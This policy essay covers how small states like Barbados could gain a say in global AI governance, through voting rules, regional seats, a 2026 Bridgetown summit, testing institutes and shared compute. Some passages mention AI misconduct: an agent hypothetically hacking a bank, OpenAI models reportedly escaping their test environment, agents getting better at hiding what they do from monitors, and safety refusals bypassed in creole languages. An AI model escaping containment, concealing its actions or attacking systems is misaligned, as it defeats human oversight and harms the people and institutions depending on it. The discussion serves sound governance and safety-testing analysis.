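Luxembourg had this problem in the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. From 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Community's executive needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so their combined votes for a proposal could total 10 or 12 but never 11. Luxembourg's one vote therefore could not change a result until the rules changed in 1973.

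Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project has a similar flaw. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the other members, including Barbados with 0.03 percent, would have no power over those decisions.

Barbados would do better on the imaginary council of 24 states that licenses training runs. Approval there takes 16 votes, including those of both superpowers. If every member voted at random, Barbados would cast the deciding vote in about 2.4 percent of ballots, and the United States and China in about 7.2 percent each, so by this measure a veto would make each superpower only about three times as powerful as Barbados.

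That comparison overstates Barbados's influence. The index treats every combination of supporters as equally likely, but allies and creditors can sway how governments vote. It also does not account for who writes the proposal or who has the staff to understand it.

### Rules that would help small members

The simplest remedy is one vote per state, as in the UN General Assembly. This can be quick, since a majority can act before the last few governments agree. But a majority of UN members can represent less than a tenth of the world's people, and large countries have good reason not to let such a majority bind them. The great powers tolerate the Assembly's voting rule partly because its resolutions are mostly recommendations.

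A double majority requires a proposal to win both a weighted vote and the support of a minimum number of members. If the five-member council required 60 votes from at least three members, each of the smallest members would have 9 percent of the voting power, compared with 5 percent if only the 60 votes were required. With 70 votes from at least three members, each would have 6 percent instead of none. Luxembourg benefited from such a rule when a proposal did not come from the Community's executive, because the proposal then needed 12 votes from at least four countries.

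The Montreal Protocol uses a double majority too. Its members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed ones. The change then binds every member without a new treaty. Requiring both majorities makes changes harder to pass, but the United States accepted this rule, and members have usually reached consensus without a vote. An AI treaty could require a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of those without.

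Countries can also share a seat. On the board of the International Monetary Fund, Barbados shares one with Canada, Ireland and nine other Caribbean countries. This keeps the board small enough to work quickly and means Barbados always has a representative with a professional staff. However, the representative is usually Canadian, because Canada has most of the group's votes. The representative also has to cast all the group's votes the same way. A seat for the Caribbean alone would represent the region more faithfully but carry much less weight.

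Rotating seats give each country a turn. Great powers accept them easily because they normally keep permanent seats for themselves. If 191 smaller states shared ten seats with two-year terms, each would serve about once every 38 years, and its officials would leave just as they had learned the work. When Saint Vincent and the Grenadines joined the UN Security Council in 2020, it partly overcame this problem by taking joint positions with the three African members, who had more diplomats and the backing of their continent.

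The last option is to require the consent of states without frontier developers for certain decisions. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in the deep ocean, has a comparable rule. Important decisions need a two-thirds vote of its 36-member council, and a majority of the developing countries on the council can block them. So can a majority of the largest investors, consumers or exporters. The United States helped negotiate these terms and could have had a guaranteed seat, but it never joined. In 2025 it moved to license deep-sea mining under its own law.

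For AI, the reserved list could include warnings to countries at risk from an incident, compensation for cross-border damage, action against states outside the treaty, and renewal of the superpowers' special powers. It would not let a small state such as Barbados decide which models an American company may train, so the United States would have less to object to. An emergency measure could take effect at once and lapse after thirty days unless the smaller states approved it.

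| Rule | What small states gain | Cost in speed | Chance of great-power consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Equal formal power | Low | Very low for binding rules |
| Double majority | Weighted votes that can still matter | Moderate, with two groups to persuade | Fair |
| Regional seats | A constant presence and shared staff | Low, once the region agrees | High |
| Rotating seats | A direct say, occasionally | Low | High |
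| Reserved powers | A veto over a few matters | High on those matters | Low, but better for a short list |

A regional seat combined with a short list of reserved powers looks like the most realistic request for small states. The seat keeps them informed between votes, and the reserved powers give the superpowers a reason to listen to them.

### What small states have won before

Climate negotiations are the best evidence of what weak countries can achieve by organising. The Alliance of Small Island States formed in 1990 and now has 39 members. Most had only a few negotiators, so they shared positions and relied on lawyers from a centre in London for help drafting proposals. In 1994 Trinidad and Tobago submitted the first draft of a climate protocol on the alliance's behalf. It would have made industrial countries cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted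 three years later, required an average cut in greenhouse gases of about 5 percent by 2012.

The alliance had more success with the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments promised to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, although many larger countries had preferred 2°C. Many governments and companies based their emissions plans on the 1.5°C target. But 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, and global emissions had still not begun to fall. The islands had far more influence on the agreement's text than on what large emitters did.

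Getting money took even longer. In 1991 the alliance proposed that industrial countries pay into an insurance pool for damage from rising seas. Governments did not agree to create a fund for climate damage until 2022, and by 2025 they had pledged less than $1 billion to it.

Consensus rules did not always protect the islands either. At the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, the chair declared the main decision adopted while the alliance's negotiators, any of whom could in theory have objected, were still outside the room agreeing on their position.

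In 2023 Vanuatu persuaded the UN General Assembly, where no superpower has a veto, to ask the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The court answered in 2025 that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. Its opinion is not binding, but lawyers can use it in national courts. The Assembly could ask the court a similar question about the duties of a government that lets a company on its territory build AI that endangers other countries.

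The Forum of Small States, which Singapore founded at the UN in 1992, is much looser. It has grown from 16 members to 108, all of which had populations under about 10 million when they joined. Members exchange information, meet senior officials together and support one another's candidates for UN posts, but they don't vote as a bloc. In 2024 Singapore and Rwanda produced a guide to AI policy for the forum's members. The forum mostly helps members hear about negotiations early and get posts, which matters to a mission with five diplomats.

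Even if all 108 members voted together, they would fall short of the 129 votes needed for two-thirds of the full Assembly, while the UN's bloc of 134 developing countries would have enough if it voted together. Tony Oweke, who represented that bloc in negotiations on AI, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies linking science and policy lose authority when political legitimacy and scientific credibility fall out of balance. Developing countries could use their numbers to influence who joins the UN's scientific panel, but using them to influence its findings as well would damage a source of evidence that many of these countries can't replace.

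The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the clearest case of countries securing the text they wanted without changing the conduct of the states it was aimed at. Its supporters negotiated under the General Assembly's rules, which give nobody a veto, and adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and the United States, Britain and France announced that they never intended to join. None of the nine has given up its weapons since the treaty took effect in 2021, although some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make them.

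Supporters expect the treaty to work slowly, by stigmatizing the weapons. The 1997 ban on landmines offers some precedent, since the United States never joined it but largely observed it for many years. But the United States sent landmines to Ukraine in 2024, and several European countries have since left the landmine treaty. If small states adopted a ban on superintelligence by themselves, the stigma would also have to take effect before somebody built it.

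### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026 Barbados and the United Nations co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Organisers had expected about 150 participants, in person and online, according to Global Issues, but Xinhua reported that more than 250 took part. They came from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. The advance list included ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts and members of the UN panel. The organisers left military AI off the agenda and did not plan to negotiate a text.

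Prime Minister Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people. She said that small states "often do not have the opportunity to share perspective" in rules that affect them (allAfrica, 2026, carrying the UN's own report). An interviewer raised the case of a frontier company's AI agent hacking a Barbadian bank. Mottley agreed that the company should have to pay, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to stop using the company's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale.

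These two remedies would help in different situations. A switch is useful when a model the government has bought misbehaves, provided a hospital or customs office can manage without the model. A switch would do little against an agent that attacked the bank from a server in another country. Compensation would cover that case, but Barbados would need a court whose judgments the company had to obey.

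Barbados is also too small a market to easily set conditions of sale. Macron suggested in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it by then. The EU could impose such a condition by itself, but Caribbean countries would have to act together. Eastern Caribbean governments have some experience with this kind of cooperation, having bought medicines jointly since 1986 to get better prices.

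Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also wanted it to spread faster, especially in poorer countries. Guterres said that AI models should not develop faster than people's ability to control their safety. At the summit, he asked for a framework on AI risks within a year. Telecompaper reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had taken account of the Norwegian-Finnish appeal.

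The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks there.

More capacity would help small states use a seat in rule-making, but an appeal for investment doesn't give them one. The amounts under discussion are also modest. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* reports that Guterres had asked in New Delhi for a global fund of $3 billion. Divided equally among the 134 countries in the developing bloc, that would be about $22 million each, which could pay for a good testing team for several years but not for a frontier model.

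A small state did control the meeting's invitations and agenda, which had not happened at any of the four earlier AI summits. Guterres told the audience that 111 of the countries at July's UN dialogue in Geneva had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, so most governments have only recently started attending such discussions.

### Regional work on AI policy

Caribbean governments had begun coordinating before the summit. On 18 June 2026 a council of trade and economic ministers from the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) endorsed a Caribbean Artificial Intelligence Policy Roadmap. A few days later, members and officials of eight parliaments in the region, including those of Barbados, Belize and Saint Lucia, met British colleagues in Anguilla. CPA UK (2026), the British branch of an association of Commonwealth parliaments, published their statement with UNESCO. The statement supports the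 roadmap as the main regional framework.

The parliamentarians also want a regional strategy for digital sovereignty, closer scrutiny of how governments buy AI, and better protection for essential services against cyberattacks. They asked each legislature to choose at least one follow-up action. In July the Caribbean Telecommunications Union, based in Trinidad, stressed that the region needs a structured framework, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026). The region has too few specialists to support several competing frameworks, so it matters that the union and the ministers work from the same one.

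The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a voluntary guide to AI ethics and governance the same year. Like the Caribbean documents, these mainly concern how countries use AI at home. Regional groups would contribute more to a global negotiation if they also agreed on a common position on frontier development. One well-prepared delegate could speak for all 14 full members of CARICOM that belong to the UN.

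### What a regional institute could test

A regional testing institute could start by testing models in local languages. The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network, reports that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. At the summit, Guterres mentioned Caribbean creoles among the affected languages.

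To test this, native speakers would write questions the way people ask them, since a literal translation from English may miss slang and dialect. The institute would put the same questions to a model in English and, say, Haitian Creole, and trained speakers would grade the answers. If the model refused in English to explain how to make a poison but explained it in Creole, the institute would have found a weakness that an attacker anywhere could exploit with translation software. Companies need this information, so the institute would have something to trade for better access.

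The results would still be uncertain. If a model gives no dangerous answers to n questions, its true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 safe answers, the rate might be as high as 0.3 percent, or 300 dangerous answers in every 100,000 conversations.

Boechat (2026) reports in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* that the panel advises governments to test models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services. Boechat adds that 83 percent of OECD members, mostly rich countries, have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 percent require a risk assessment before deployment. A Caribbean government that required these tests would therefore be ahead of many richer ones.

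Much less is possible with frontier models, because companies usually sell access to a model without revealing its weights.

| What the institute wants to know | Could it check today? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and refusals in local languages | Yes, with ordinary paid access |
| How an AI agent behaves in a copy of a local bank's or port's software | Yes, if the owner provides the copy |
| What an open-weight model can do without its safeguards | Yes, with enough chips and skilled staff |
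| What a closed model can do without its safeguards | Only if the company agrees |
| Whether a company has changed a closed model since the test | Not reliably |
| How a company trains and uses unreleased models | No |

The most serious dangers are at the bottom of the table. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July during a company's own evaluation, where no customer could have observed them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined that case in September, and its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that more capable agents are becoming harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do, and that a local failure could spread across borders. Good test results in Bridgetown would therefore be weak evidence that a frontier model was under control.

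Paid access also has legal limits. Companies often forbid customers to attack a model's safeguards, so without written permission, the institute might lose its account halfway through a test. Most companies can refuse that permission. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the agreement American executives signed with President Trump in September relies mainly on self-regulation.

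The Caribbean's shared medicines regulator has limited capacity, so it relies on approvals by larger authorities instead of repeating every clinical trial, and checks that the product on sale is the one they approved. An AI institute could similarly rely on British or American tests for hacking and loss of control, and do its own work on language and local systems. It would depend on foreign judgement about the worst risks, but could reduce that dependence by sending staff to join the foreign teams. They would learn how the tests work and whether the published results leave anything out.

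The institute could build on an existing network. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a UN-supported training network has 27 centres of excellence in five regions. One or two of these centres could specialise in testing and serve their neighbours.

### Regional pools of processors

Participants in Bridgetown proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies jointly pay for regional pools of graphics processors, so that every country has a basic level of computing power. A pool could run open models on confidential government data, adapt them to local languages and support the institute's tests.

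A pool of 256 H100 chips would cost $8 million at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen, plus the building, electricity and staff. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the pool could complete a training run of 10²² operations in about eleven hours, but would need more than twelve years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which California's frontier rules begin. The pool could therefore make AI more useful in the Caribbean, but would not give the region any influence over frontier development.

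A region with $8 million should probably pay native speakers and engineers first, and rent chips instead of buying them. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the UN panel found that countries can adapt language models at modest cost using open models, rented computing power and carefully selected local data. It also found that data has the highest reuse value but attracts the least investment. Owning chips makes more sense for processing medical or police records that governments can't send abroad. It also gives partial protection if a foreign cloud company cuts off service, though the region would still need foreign suppliers for repairs and replacements.

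Members would also have to agree on how to share the pool. If each received time in proportion to its contribution, the largest economies could take nearly all of it, and the smallest might not get enough to finish a single project. Guaranteeing every member a minimum would prevent that. Members could also reserve some capacity for emergencies such as hurricanes. Splitting the chips between two islands would make it less likely that one hurricane disabled them all.
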